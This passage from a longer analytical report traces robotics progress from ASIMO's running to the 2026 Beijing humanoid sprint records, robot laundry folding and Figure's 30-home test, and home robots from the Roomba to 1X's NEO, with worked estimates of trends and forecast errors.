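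Walking speed did not rise steadily. ASIMO in 2000 walked at about a third of the speed that Honda's experimental legs had reached by 1993. As with the Stanford Cart, speed fell because the builders had set themselves a harder task. P1, from 1993, added a torso and arms but took its power and computing from outside. P2 carried its own batteries and computers and weighed 210 kilograms. Honda then made its robots smaller so that they could work in ordinary rooms, and ASIMO stood only 120 centimetres tall.

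According to Honda (2000), an operator gave commands to the first version of ASIMO from a workstation or with a portable controller. To run, later versions had to absorb the shock of each landing and keep their feet from slipping when they pressed only lightly on the floor. Honda gave them stiffer and lighter legs, faster motors and circuits, and a torso that bent and twisted to counter spin. In 2005, ASIMO ran with both feet off the ground for 0.08 seconds in each step, about as long as a jogger does. The 2011 version could also act without an operator and, in the middle of a movement, change where its foot would land.

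### The falls of 2015

In June 2015 DARPA, which had run the desert races, held the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots prompted by the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Each robot had one hour to complete eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, getting out of it and going through a door. Human operators helped remotely over a radio link that the organisers deliberately made unreliable.

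Neely (2015) summed up the two days for American public radio as 23 robots and dozens of falls. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes one robot that fell in the first hours and apparently never recovered, another that fell while getting out of the vehicle and leaked hydraulic fluid, and a third that its team carried off on a stretcher. The winner, from the Korean institute KAIST, finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. It could kneel and roll on wheels on its knees. Its team leader, Jun Ho Oh, told IEEE Spectrum that he chose wheels because walking on two legs was still unstable and a single error could be catastrophic.

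Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* called the contest a failure, while Crowe (2015), in *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, thought that people had expected too much. The scores partly support Crowe. Robohub reported that only three of the 16 teams won more than half the available points at the trials in December 2013. In 2015, ten of 23 did so on a harder course, with robots that carried their own power. The earlier robots had also fallen, but safety ropes had caught them, according to another Robohub article, so counting falls would have given the false impression that robots were getting worse.

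The falls did reveal real weaknesses. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports one team's view that its robot, an Atlas, was too top-heavy and its arms too weak for it to get up reliably. The robots also avoided touching things, whereas an unsteady person will grab a nearby support. Four years after ASIMO ran at 9 km/h, most of these robots could not be trusted to walk through a door without someone there to pick them up if they fell.

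### The sprint records of 2025 and 2026

Beijing held the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025 and the second a year later. At the second, Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, ran the 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the opening day and 8.86 in a later round. Global Times (2026) reported that the robot won the final on 26 August in 8.64 seconds, an average of 41.7 km/h.

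Reports of the best 100-metre time in 2025 differ. Global Times gives "over 12 seconds", but the Spanish-language site OhMyGeek reports that Tiangong won in 21.50 seconds. The second is much more likely. The winner of the 1,500 metres that year took 6 minutes and 34 seconds, an average of 3.8 metres per second. Running 100 metres in 21.50 seconds implies 4.7 metres per second, a plausible difference between a short race and a long one. A time just over 12 seconds would make the sprinter more than twice as fast as the distance runner, whereas in 2026 the speeds in the two events differed by only about 9%.

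On that basis, the winner's speed rose 2.5-fold in a year, from 16.7 to 41.7 km/h. Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026) gives the new 1,500-metre time as 2 minutes and 21.64 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as the year before. In April 2026 another robot, Lightning, from the smartphone maker Honor, ran a half-marathon (21 km) in a net time of 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of 25 km/h. In 2011, ASIMO could run for 40 minutes on a charge, enough to cover 6 km at its top speed.

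The robots also needed less help. In 2025 many operators ran beside their robots, and the robots sometimes knocked them over. In 2026 the sprinters were too fast for any operator to keep up with. The rules that year required robots to run by themselves in every event except the two obstacle races, and an operator could only give the command to start.

### Why the robots became faster

Better electric motors are part of the explanation. Raibert's two-legged machine used hydraulics, which can deliver a lot of force but need a pump, and his laboratory tried burning fuel inside the leg to get rid of the pump and engine. MIT later built a running robot with light electric motors that produced high torque and wasted little energy as heat. R&D World contrasts it with Boston Dynamics' BigDog, which carried a heavy petrol engine and hydraulics. The MIT motors could also change a leg's stiffness quickly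 when the robot was pushed or met rough ground. ASIMO already had electric motors, but the newer ones could drive a leg hard and respond quickly without overheating.

Tiangong's builders made improvements of this kind between the two Games. They told Yicai Global that they had fitted more powerful motors and better cooling, and made the robot lighter and more streamlined. According to Global Times, they also replaced software that followed the track's lines with software that located the robot on a map.

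Training in simulation changed how engineers produce the control program. Honda's engineers worked out their three balance controls by hand, and Raibert's worked out their rule for placing the foot the same way. In the newer method, a neural network reads the robot's joint angles and tilt many times a second and sends a target position to each joint. The training program scores each simulated attempt to run, for example by how fast the robot went and whether it stayed up, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. Engineers also vary the simulated friction, weight and motor delay between attempts. A network that works under all these variations is more likely to work on the real robot, whose exact properties nobody knows.

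Raibert's laboratory had worked on a similar idea earlier. By 1995 his colleagues had a program that automatically retuned the controls of a simulated four-legged robot after they made its body three times as heavy or its legs half as long. The program adjusted the settings of a controller that people had designed, whereas a neural network can learn most of the controller. An observer in 1995 could therefore have foreseen the method, but not how much cheap computing would later add to it.

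Simulation's contribution to the 2026 records is uncertain. Tiangong's builders told Global Times that they had optimised their motion control, but the report does not explain how. Simulation was already widely used for legged robots in 2025, when the winning time was 21.50 seconds, so it can't account for all of the following year's gain.

Manufacturing and competition also mattered. The chief technology officer of MirrorMe, which makes a running humanoid called Bolt, told Chinese television that his company draws on parts and processes from the car industry. A robot maker in 1988 had to develop much of this itself. The Games brought in 2,056 robots from 666 teams and gave companies a public reason to concentrate on running. Unitree, which won the 1,500 metres in 2025, took no medal on the track a year later. Because a record is the best of many attempts, it tends to improve as more teams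 enter, even if the typical robot gets no faster.

### Stopping safely near people

Tiangong Ultra is designed for track events. An investor at the Games told Yicai Global that robots built and heavily optimised for the competition tend to do better there, and that the results do not represent what robots can do in the real world.

After finishing its 8.86-second run, Tiangong hit a padded barrier beyond the line and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. OhMyGeek reports a small fire in its torso and says another robot fell apart during the other semi-final. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone because balance, impacts and mechanical strength all become harder to manage as speed rises. But he thought the fall raised more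 meaningful questions, such as whether a robot can stop safely, notice an unexpected obstacle, and recover from a mistake and carry on working.

Higher speed makes the first of these much harder. A robot that brakes at half the acceleration of gravity needs about 65 centimetres to stop from ASIMO's top speed of 9 km/h and about 14 metres to stop from Tiangong's average speed. The energy of a collision also rises with the square of speed. MirrorMe's Bolt weighs 75 kilograms and can reportedly reach 11 metres per second. At that speed it would have about 30 times the kinetic energy of ASIMO at full speed.

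Honda had run into the safety problem with a much smaller and slower robot. ASIMO gave demonstrations for more than 20 years, and its units walked a combined 7,907 kilometres. In *What We Learned From ASIMO*, the company recalls asking what would happen if the robot fell where children were standing. It concluded that a fully autonomous two-legged robot for places where people live would need new laws and a long period of further research. Honda turned to robots that move on balls and wheels, and tested one as a guide at Narita airport.

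The 2026 Games included household tasks and hotel work as well as races. *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, wrote during the event that housekeeping and caregiving robots were still in the pilot phase.

### What an observer would have forecast

The table shows what several observers would have predicted for August 2026 by extending a trend they could see at the time. The estimates for 2000 use the assumed 30-centimetre step for E0.

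| Date of forecast | Trend extended | Forecast for 2026 (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | E0 to ASIMO, if E0 took 5 seconds a step | 64 |
| 2000 | E0 to ASIMO, if E0 took 15 seconds a step | 480 |
| 2011 | ASIMO since 2000, at a constant doubling time | 93 |
| 2011 | ASIMO since 2000, with the same gain in km/h each year | 19 |
| 2012 | Record for any legged robot since 1988, at a constant doubling time | 35 |
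| August 2025 | ASIMO in 2011 to Tiangong in 2025, at a constant doubling time | 17.5 |

The actual figure was 41.7 km/h. The closest forecast, from 2012, is about 16% too low, but it depends on two machines, one held upright and the other with four legs. The two forecasts from 2011 differ by a factor of almost five, although they use the same pair of speeds.

The August 2025 forecast covered only one year but was too low by a factor of 2.4. This error was slightly larger than that of the steeper 2011 forecast, which was too high. The speeds in the table imply a doubling time of about 15 years between 2011 and 2025, but only about nine months in the following year. Over the whole period since ASIMO's introduction in 2000, speed grew 26-fold, doubling every 5.5 years on average, which is slightly slower than in Honda's first 25 years. A forecast made in 2000 that extended Honda's average rate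 since 1986, using the faster figure for E0, would have been only about 50% too high, even though most of the gain came in the last year.

None of these calculations uses expert opinion, although surveys had asked AI researchers when a two-legged robot would outrun people. The calculations also don't predict how robots would be used. In 2000 Honda's president hoped that ASIMO would lead to "a partner for people", and anyone who took rising speed as a sign of progress towards that goal would have expected far too much by 2026.

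## Robot hands from stacking blocks to folding laundry

Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University writes in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet reliably handle the whole job of doing laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing. He considers laundry a better test of a robot for everyday life than sprinting. He notes that a sprinting robot has a clear track and a fixed finish line, while a robot folding laundry may have to deal with a shirt that is inside out, has one sleeve trapped under a towel, and changes shape as soon as the robot picks it up.

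Progress in robot hands is harder to measure than progress in running, where 100-metre times can be compared. Towel folding comes closest to a repeated test, because several groups have attempted it since 2010.

### From blocks to fingers

The block-moving robot arms of the 1960s were very slow, even though researchers made the job easier by using white blocks on a black table. Moravec blames the computers. A single picture filled the memory, scanning it took seconds, and any serious analysis took hours. Factories avoided the problem by putting each part in the same place every time, so an arm could repeat a fixed path without vision.

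In the early 1980s engineers built robot hands with several jointed fingers. Kenneth Salisbury's hand at Stanford had three fingers with three joints each, enough to hold an object by the fingertips and turn it without putting it down. A team from the University of Utah and MIT built one with four fingers. But software that could use so many joints on everyday objects did not exist, so a projection based on the number of joints would have predicted human dexterity too early. A robot that folded towels at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010 had simple two-fingered grippers.

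### Friction, touch and cloth

A robot crossing a room can safely be 10 centimetres off course, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Rivière and Denain (2026) use this example in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, to explain why navigation is ahead of manipulation, the handling of objects. Navigation mostly requires avoiding contact, whereas manipulation requires touching objects with the right force.

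The right force depends on friction. If two fingers squeeze a glass from opposite sides, they can hold it up only if:

squeezing force ≥ weight / (2 × coefficient of friction)

The coefficient of friction measures how well two surfaces grip each other. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If the coefficient is 0.5, two fingers holding the glass must each press with at least 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.1, each must press with at least 15. A camera can't measure the coefficient, and too much force may break the glass. People feel the glass start to slip and tighten their grip without thinking about it, but a robot without touch sensors may detect the slip only when its camera shows the glass falling.

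Cloth is also harder to handle than blocks because its shape changes. Six numbers describe a rigid block's position and orientation, three for each. Describing a towel by a coarse grid of 100 points takes 300 numbers, and when the towel is crumpled, its folds hide many of those points. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, explains that a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to grip, and that a small slip of one finger can make the material bunch up or fall.

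These difficulties also limit training in simulation, which has worked well for running. An Economist article that Hindustan Times republished in late 2026 cites what Jim Fan of the chipmaker Nvidia calls the "blind gymnast" problem. Robots trained in simulation repeat a routine like a blindfolded gymnast, and they crash when they meet an unexpected kerb or child. Simulated floors are fairly realistic, but a wet glass or a crumpled towel is much harder to simulate accurately.

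### The Berkeley towel experiment

Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues programmed the Berkeley robot by hand. It lifted a crumpled towel from a table and turned it in front of its cameras. The software compared several views to find where the cloth's edges met at a corner. It used the towel's shape and ignored its colour and pattern, so the robot could handle towels it had never seen. The robot gripped one corner, found a second, stretched the cloth between its two grippers and folded it on the table.

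The robot was dependable but took far longer than a person. Its method depended on towels being rectangular, so the team would have had to design another routine for shirts. An observer could reasonably have predicted that faster computers would make the robot faster, but not how long people would take to write a program for every kind of garment.

### How a robot foundation model works

By 2026 the leading companies had replaced most of this hand-written procedure with robot foundation models. These are large neural networks, trained on many tasks, that turn images and instructions into robot movements.

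Training usually has two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network learns from a very large and varied collection. Many developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web. Others use generated video, simulated robots or recordings of real ones. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the network learns a particular job from examples. A person typically operates the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the position of every joint. The training program then gives the network the recorded images and compares its output with what the person did. In the simplest version, it adjusts the network to reduce:

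error = average of (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

This method, imitation learning, has a well-known weakness. If the robot makes a small mistake, its cameras may show a scene unlike any in the recordings. Its next movement is then likely to be worse, and the errors build up. Developers therefore need recordings of recovery from mistakes as well as of smooth success.

Figure's model, Helix, shows how such a network runs on a robot. The Decoder reported that the first version had two networks. One, with 7 billion adjustable numbers, processed the images and the spoken instruction seven to nine times a second. The other, with 80 million, used the result to send movement commands 200 times a second, or about 25 for each new reading of the scene. Figure's *Helix* explains that the work was split because a robot can reconsider its goal slowly but has to correct its fingers quickly.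 Together, the two networks controlled 35 separate movements, down to individual fingers. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version with a third network, for balance, that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

Figure says it used the same network design for folding laundry as for sorting packages, and changed only the training data. The main difference from 2010 is that a new task now requires new recordings but not necessarily a new program. This could make progress much faster than the Berkeley experiment suggested, if the recordings are available and the skill carries over to new places.

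The evidence that general pretraining helps is fairly good. According to Rivière and Denain, the Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models that had each been trained on one task, in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

But a skill doesn't transfer automatically from one robot to another. As Fung points out, a robot arm bolted to a table can reach forward without losing its balance, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet. The Open X-Embodiment research project has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot to find out what they can learn from each other.

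### Speed and success at folding

Rivière and Denain collected results for the two best-documented folding robots of early 2026, which came from Physical Intelligence and Dyna Robotics. *Figure新模型来了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Figure's robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels in one of the company's September 2026 videos, or about 80 seconds each. The table lists speed and success separately because they don't rise together.

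| Robot and task | Speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, T-shirts and shorts | Not given | 95% |
| Physical Intelligence, jeans | A tenth of human speed or less | 75% |
| Dyna, napkins in a 24-hour run | About 60% of human speed | 99.4% |
| Dyna, towels for ten businesses | Not given | 99% accepted |
| Figure, towels in unfamiliar homes | About 80 seconds each in one video | 62% of attempts |

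Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies, which count different things. Dyna's percentages apply to single items, while Figure counted an attempt as a success only if the robot folded every towel. If each attempt involved four towels, as in the video, and failures were independent, a 62% success rate would mean the robot folded about 89% of individual towels correctly.

Dyna has the best evidence of reliability. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, and its commercial service folded over 200,000 towels in three months. But napkins and towels of standard sizes are the easiest kind of laundry. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, and the comparison with human speed implies that a person would need a full minute, which is a little odd. Either the fold was elaborate or the comparison left out some of the robot's pauses.

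Physical Intelligence's model handles more variety. It can fold 50 items it has never seen, in a home that is also new to it. It is much slower with awkward clothes, taking about 20 times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that starts inside out.

Rivière and Denain don't think speed is the main obstacle, because a robot can work for 20 hours a day or while its owner is out. This is more convincing for a home than for a business. A robot that works at a fifth of human speed for 20 hours does only as much as a person does in four hours, half an ordinary shift.

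### Figure's test in 30 homes

In September 2026, Figure ran the largest published test of household manipulation in unfamiliar settings. Its chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026).

The company had trained its new model, Helix 2.5, on these three jobs, but in other places and with other objects. A separate fixed version of the model did each job, and the company made no adjustments from home to home. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules, which Figure fixed beforehand:

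- **Living room:** the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each toy.
- **Towels:** the corners of each folded towel had to lie within an inch of each other, and the robot had three minutes per towel.
- **Bed:** the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, and the duvet had to be smooth. The limit was a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

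An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole job. If a person stepped in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to the Kommersant columnist Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. In *免特訓直接上工！*, the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews reports success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. These rates are consistent with 140 attempts at each task.

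To clear the room, the robot had to pick up about 14 toys without losing one. If failures were independent, a 40% chance of clearing the room implies about a 94% chance of success with each toy, so the low score doesn't mean that picking up a toy is harder than folding a towel. The same compounding of failures would have hidden Shakey's progress on long plans.

With 420 attempts, the 56% has a margin of error of about five percentage points from chance alone. The true margin is wider, because attempts in the same home resemble each other. A bigger uncertainty is whether the 30 rented homes, which the company chose, resemble homes with families in them. Independent experts have not reviewed the results, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. But the rules were strict, and Figure posted about four hours of video.

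### What the 9% comparison measured

Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. Contributors around the world record the videos with a phone app or wearable cameras. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, every 1,000 hours of video include 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. By September 2026, the collection was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day.

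To measure what this added, Figure trained a second model with the same design and the same examples of the three jobs but no pretraining. It succeeded in 9% of attempts. (Леви gives 8.3%.)

Figure compared the two models at a single time, so the difference between 9% and 56%, which some news reports described as a rise, can't be used to estimate a doubling time. The 9% model was also a weak baseline because it started from random settings. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on images and language, and might have done much better. The experiment is strong evidence that videos of people help a robot that would otherwise have only the task examples, but it doesn't show how much better they are than the older pretraining on images and language.

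The size of the gain also depends on the measure. The success rate rose sixfold, but the failure rate fell only by about half, from 91% to 44%.

A household robot would need to do several jobs in a row. If it succeeds at each with a probability of 56% and the failures are independent, its chance of completing five is:

0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.055

That is less than 6%. To have a 90% chance of completing all five, the robot would need to succeed at each about 98% of the time. Assuming independence is pessimistic, because if the robot does well in some homes and badly in others, it will complete all five in a larger share of homes, though that share can't exceed 56%.

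Raising the success rate from 56% to 99% means going from 2.3 attempts per failure to 100, which takes about five and a half doublings. If the number doubles every year, the robot will reach 99% around 2032. If it doubles every five years, that will take until about 2054. Nobody has published enough repeated tests in unfamiliar homes to say which is closer. The gap in towel-folding speed is smaller. Rivière and Denain's February 2026 estimate for Figure and Physical Intelligence is that their robots fold towels at a fifth of human speed, so matching a person would take little more than two doublings.

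Figure warned that it had not solved general humanoid robotics, Market Business News reported. Tests at Physical Intelligence also showed limits. The company attempted a "Robot Olympics" of difficult everyday tasks proposed by an outside roboticist, and succeeded in about 52% of its attempts after collecting less than nine hours of examples for most tasks. Physical Intelligence ran the trials itself, so only the choice of tasks was independent. Rivière and Denain, who are outsiders, classed laundry folding as "validated in lab", one stage short of a pilot deployment, but they mostly reviewed developers' results and ran no trials of their own.

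### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks predicted in 2025 that the dexterity of robots in practical use would remain "pathetic" beyond 2036 compared with human hands. He argues that current methods can't produce human dexterity because they learn from data that leave out touch. A video shows where a person's fingers go but not how hard they press or when the cloth begins to slip. On this view, collecting more video won't fix the problem.

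Robots have already done some jobs that seem to require touch. Physical Intelligence's robot can put a key in a lock and turn it, which the Robot Olympics calls a "crazy hard precision skill", especially without force sensing. A model from ByteDance succeeds in threading shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time. These results suggest that a camera can sometimes replace touch. But both robots took about five times as long as a person, and neither company showed that the skill worked on other locks or shoes.

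Developers are also adding touch sensors. Figure's newest robot has them in its hands, along with cameras in its palms, and the company says the sensors and cameras let it pick out single pills and push measured amounts from a syringe. If such sensors become common, robots could collect touch data as they work. Brooks's argument would then apply to the data of the mid-2020s, and his prediction for 2036 would depend on how fast the new data accumulated. But people's phone videos, the fastest-growing part of Figure's data, would still contain no touch data.

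*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* gives another reason not to judge a method from early results. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology added recordings of people to a robot's training. The recordings helped only when the model's earlier training on robots had been large and varied enough. A researcher who had tried this on a smaller scale would have seen no benefit and might have concluded that the method didn't work. The finding weakens forecasts that present methods will fail when those forecasts are based on the failure of small trials. It can't show that scale will replace touch, because a camera could record the new skills in the experiment.

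### The hand as hardware and its control

The Economist's article claims that the best robot hands are now at least as dexterous as human ones, which seems to contradict Brooks. But they could both be right, because the article is describing how many ways the fingers can move and how precisely, while Brooks is predicting what robots will be able to do with their hands in ordinary use, which also depends on sensing and control. The same article quotes Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, as saying that robot hands can't match human ones for sensitivity. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

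Remote operation is a rough way to test whether a robot's hardware or its software is holding it back. If a person can do a chore through the robot's hands, the mechanism is good enough for that chore and the software falls short. If the person fails too, the fault may lie in the hand or in how little the operator can feel through it. The Chinese company AgiBot has workers do chores through robots to record training data, in a 3,000-square-metre building in Shanghai that includes a mock convenience store.

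Many jobs don't need a human-like hand. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm in an area closed to people, stows books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't manage an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind are more than 99% reliable. In a ten-month trial at a BMW factory in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts, or one every 50 seconds, behind extra safety barriers. Brooks's "pathetic" is too harsh for these machines if they are judged by useful work, but like Shakey, they succeed in settings arranged around them.

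Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, takes nearly the opposite view from Brooks. He told The Economist that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks. This assumes robots will reach the reliability that Brooks says won't come. Gajewski expects that in less than two years a robot will assemble copies of itself.

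One of the chores on Moravec's 2003 list, assembling furniture, is a simpler version of the same challenge. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain put furniture assembly in their lowest category, "early research stage". The best robot they found could position one kind of wooden plank, with special handles on the last piece, while a person drove in all the screws.

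## Home robots since the Roomba of 2002

The Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, went on sale in the United States in September 2002 for about $200. Brooks and two other engineers from MIT had founded its maker, iRobot, in 1990. Unlike Shakey and the Stanford Cart, which never left the laboratory, the Roomba was a product from the start. Its 25-year period ends in 2027.

### How the first Roomba worked

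The first Roomba had no camera and no map. Like Brooks's earlier robot Allen, it linked its sensors closely to its motors through a few simple rules. It began by driving in a widening spiral. When its front bumper hit something, it turned and drove in a new direction. Sometimes it followed a wall, using an infrared sensor on its side. Other infrared sensors on its front edge pointed down at the floor. If no reflection came back, as at the top of a staircase, the robot stopped and backed away.

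None of these rules depended on where the robot was. Moravec's customers rejected robots that worked without fault for a month and then got lost. The Roomba kept no record of its position, so it could not get lost in this way.

The drawback was wasted effort. If a robot's path is effectively random, the share of the floor it misses is roughly:

share missed = e^(−area swept / area of floor)

By the time the Roomba has swept an area equal to the whole floor, it has gone over some parts several times and missed about 37% of the floor. After sweeping twice that area, it has still missed 14%, and after three times, 5%. It is more likely to miss corners and the spaces under chairs. This hardly mattered to owners who were out at work, since a missed patch does no harm and the robot would probably reach it another day.

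The owner also did part of the job by picking up socks and cables beforehand, emptying a small bin and plugging the robot in to charge. Shakey's builders had similarly prepared its rooms to make its task easier.

### What later vacuums added

| Addition | Early example | What it does in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Neato XV-11 (2010), Roomba 980 (2015) | Lets the robot clean in rows, go back to its charger and resume where it stopped |
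| Self-emptying | Roomba i7+ (2018) | A base station sucks the dust into a bag that lasts for weeks |
| Recognition of obstacles | Roomba j7 (2021) | A camera and a neural network pick out cables and pet mess, and the robot steers round them |
| Arm | Roborock Saros Z70 (2025) | Lifts socks and other light objects out of the way |
| Stair climbing | Prototypes from Dreame and Eufy (2025) | Carries the vacuum to another floor |

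The Roomba 980 worked out its own movement by tracking features in camera images, as the Cart had done in 1979. The idea took 36 years to get from a laboratory to iRobot's vacuums.

Most of these additions saved the owner work without letting the robot do a new chore. Mapping made cleaning faster, self-emptying removed a daily task, and obstacle recognition reduced the tidying needed beforehand. The arm is the exception because it lets the robot pick up objects such as socks, though it can lift only light ones.

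### Many robots, few chores

Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reports that iRobot had put 55 million cleaning robots into homes by 2026. That is an average of about 2.3 million a year since 2002, though many of those robots must have worn out. Over the same period, the company's home robots went from vacuuming to one additional chore, mopping. Other firms made robots that mow lawns. Epoch AI's review values the market for cleaning and mowing robots at $10 billion and calls the machines ubiquitous "despite limited and narrow capabilities".

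An observer in 2002 could have correctly predicted large sales of home robots, but would have been wrong to expect them to do much around the house besides clean. Moravec, for example, expected simple cleaning machines to lead to general household robots.

iRobot did not get that far. In December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy and proposed handing control to its main Chinese supplier, Shenzhen Picea Robotics, in a deal that left shareholders with nothing, as Bloomberg's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reported. Amazon had agreed to buy the company for $1.7 billion in 2022, but the deal collapsed in January 2024 under scrutiny from European regulators, according to PredictStreet (2025).

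iRobot's bankruptcy is weak evidence against the technology. Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*, put the company's share of the American robot-vacuum market at 42% when it filed. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘It’s a cage match’*, reported that co-founder Colin Angle blamed Chinese competition and a Chinese market that favoured domestic products. Angle was chief executive for most of the company's life, so he had reason to blame outside causes. Still, a company rarely loses ground to many rivals unless its product has become fairly easy to make. The bankruptcy does show that selling tens of millions of simple robots need not pay for the development of a general one.

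### Gates's comparison with personal computers

In *A Robot in Every Home*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates (2007) argued that robotics stood where computing had stood in the mid-1970s, and he expected home robots to follow the path of the personal computer. He compared factory robots to mainframes, while start-ups were selling toys, hobby kits and niche products such as robot vacuums. He attributed computing's takeoff partly to Microsoft's version of the programming language BASIC, which let a program written for one machine run on another. Robot builders had nothing like it and usually started from scratch.

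Microsoft offered a set of programming tools for robots called Robotics Studio. One of them dealt with a timing problem. A conventional program reads all the sensors, calculates a response, commands the motors and starts again. If the robot reaches the top of a staircase while the program is still processing old readings, it may drive over the edge before the new ones have any effect. Microsoft's tools made it easier to process each sensor's readings independently, so that the robot could brake at once. The kit also included a simulator for testing designs before building them.

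Gates was right about sensors and computing. He noted that the price of laser range finders had fallen from about $10,000 to $2,000 within a few years, and by 2010 Neato was selling a vacuum with one built in for about $400. He had expected robots to use a home PC's computing power, but processors became so cheap that this was unnecessary.

Standard software arrived more slowly, and Microsoft did not supply it. Scientific American's *A Robot in Every Home?* describes a later attempt at a common platform, built around the Kinect depth camera from Microsoft's games console. Researchers largely settled on a free alternative, the Robot Operating System. Nvidia now sells robot makers an onboard computer and simulators, which is closer to what Gates had in mind.

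The analogy with computers fails for household chores. A program that works on one computer will work on millions, because keyboards and screens are much the same everywhere. Kitchens differ, and Epoch AI found that developers had rarely shown a robot applying a skill to new objects and places. Computers in the 1970s could already calculate reliably and needed to become cheaper and easier to use, whereas no robot in 2007 could fold a family's laundry at any price. Gates acknowledged that getting robots to sense and react to their surroundings had proved much harder than expected, but thought researchers were starting to find the answers.

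An illustration in his article shows five household robots linked to a PC. They clean floors, mow the lawn, keep watch, dispense food and medicine, and fold laundry. Nearly 20 years later, only the floor-cleaning and lawn-mowing robots are common.

The article also quotes two forecasts. The International Federation of Robotics counted two million personal robots in 2004 and expected another seven million by 2008. If that rate of growth had continued, there would now be nearly eight billion, or about one for every person alive. The Japanese Robot Association was more cautious and expected annual sales of personal robots to rise from about $5 billion to more than $50 billion by 2025. Epoch AI's figure of $10 billion is a fifth of that, although it covers only robots that clean or mow and so excludes toys.

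Gates did foresee what most of the successful machines would look like. He expected specialised devices so unlike the robots of science fiction that people would probably stop calling them robots.

### NEO, a humanoid for sale

Some companies are now developing human-shaped robots that could in principle do any chore, rather than machines built for just one. The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and wears a soft knitted suit. Synthetic tendons move its joints and limit the force it can exert by accident. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's newest hands can sense touch and control their grip, but that the robot still lacks reliable autonomy.

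The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters that October. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that a person in a virtual reality headset controlled NEO throughout, so it completed no tasks on its own. Even with this help, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it almost fell while closing the dishwasher, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* on the Czech site smartmania.cz. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, said NEO would do most tasks by itself in 2026, though not very well at first.

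According to smartmania.cz, the first owners of 1X's NEO will get a robot that can do only basic chores alone and is blocked from cooking altogether. For anything harder, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body remotely. The owner must approve each session, and rings of light on the robot's head change colour while the employee is in control. 1X promises to blur people on camera and to let owners put rooms off limits, but NEO can't enter those rooms at all, even to clean a bathroom.

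In April 2026, 1X opened a factory in California that could build 10,000 robots a year. 1X (2026) announced that its first year's output, more than 10,000 robots, had sold out in five days. But a reservation requires only a refundable $200, so 10,000 reservations commit buyers to at most $2 million, compared with the $200 million they would pay at full price. At the time, the factory's robots were going to 1X's own laboratory and home tests. The company planned its first customer deliveries for 2026, but on 10 November smartmania.cz still referred to the first owners in the future tense. Customers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest.

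Tesla is further behind. Lambert reports that the company has pushed deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027 and blames the delay on hands, durability and AI (*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026).

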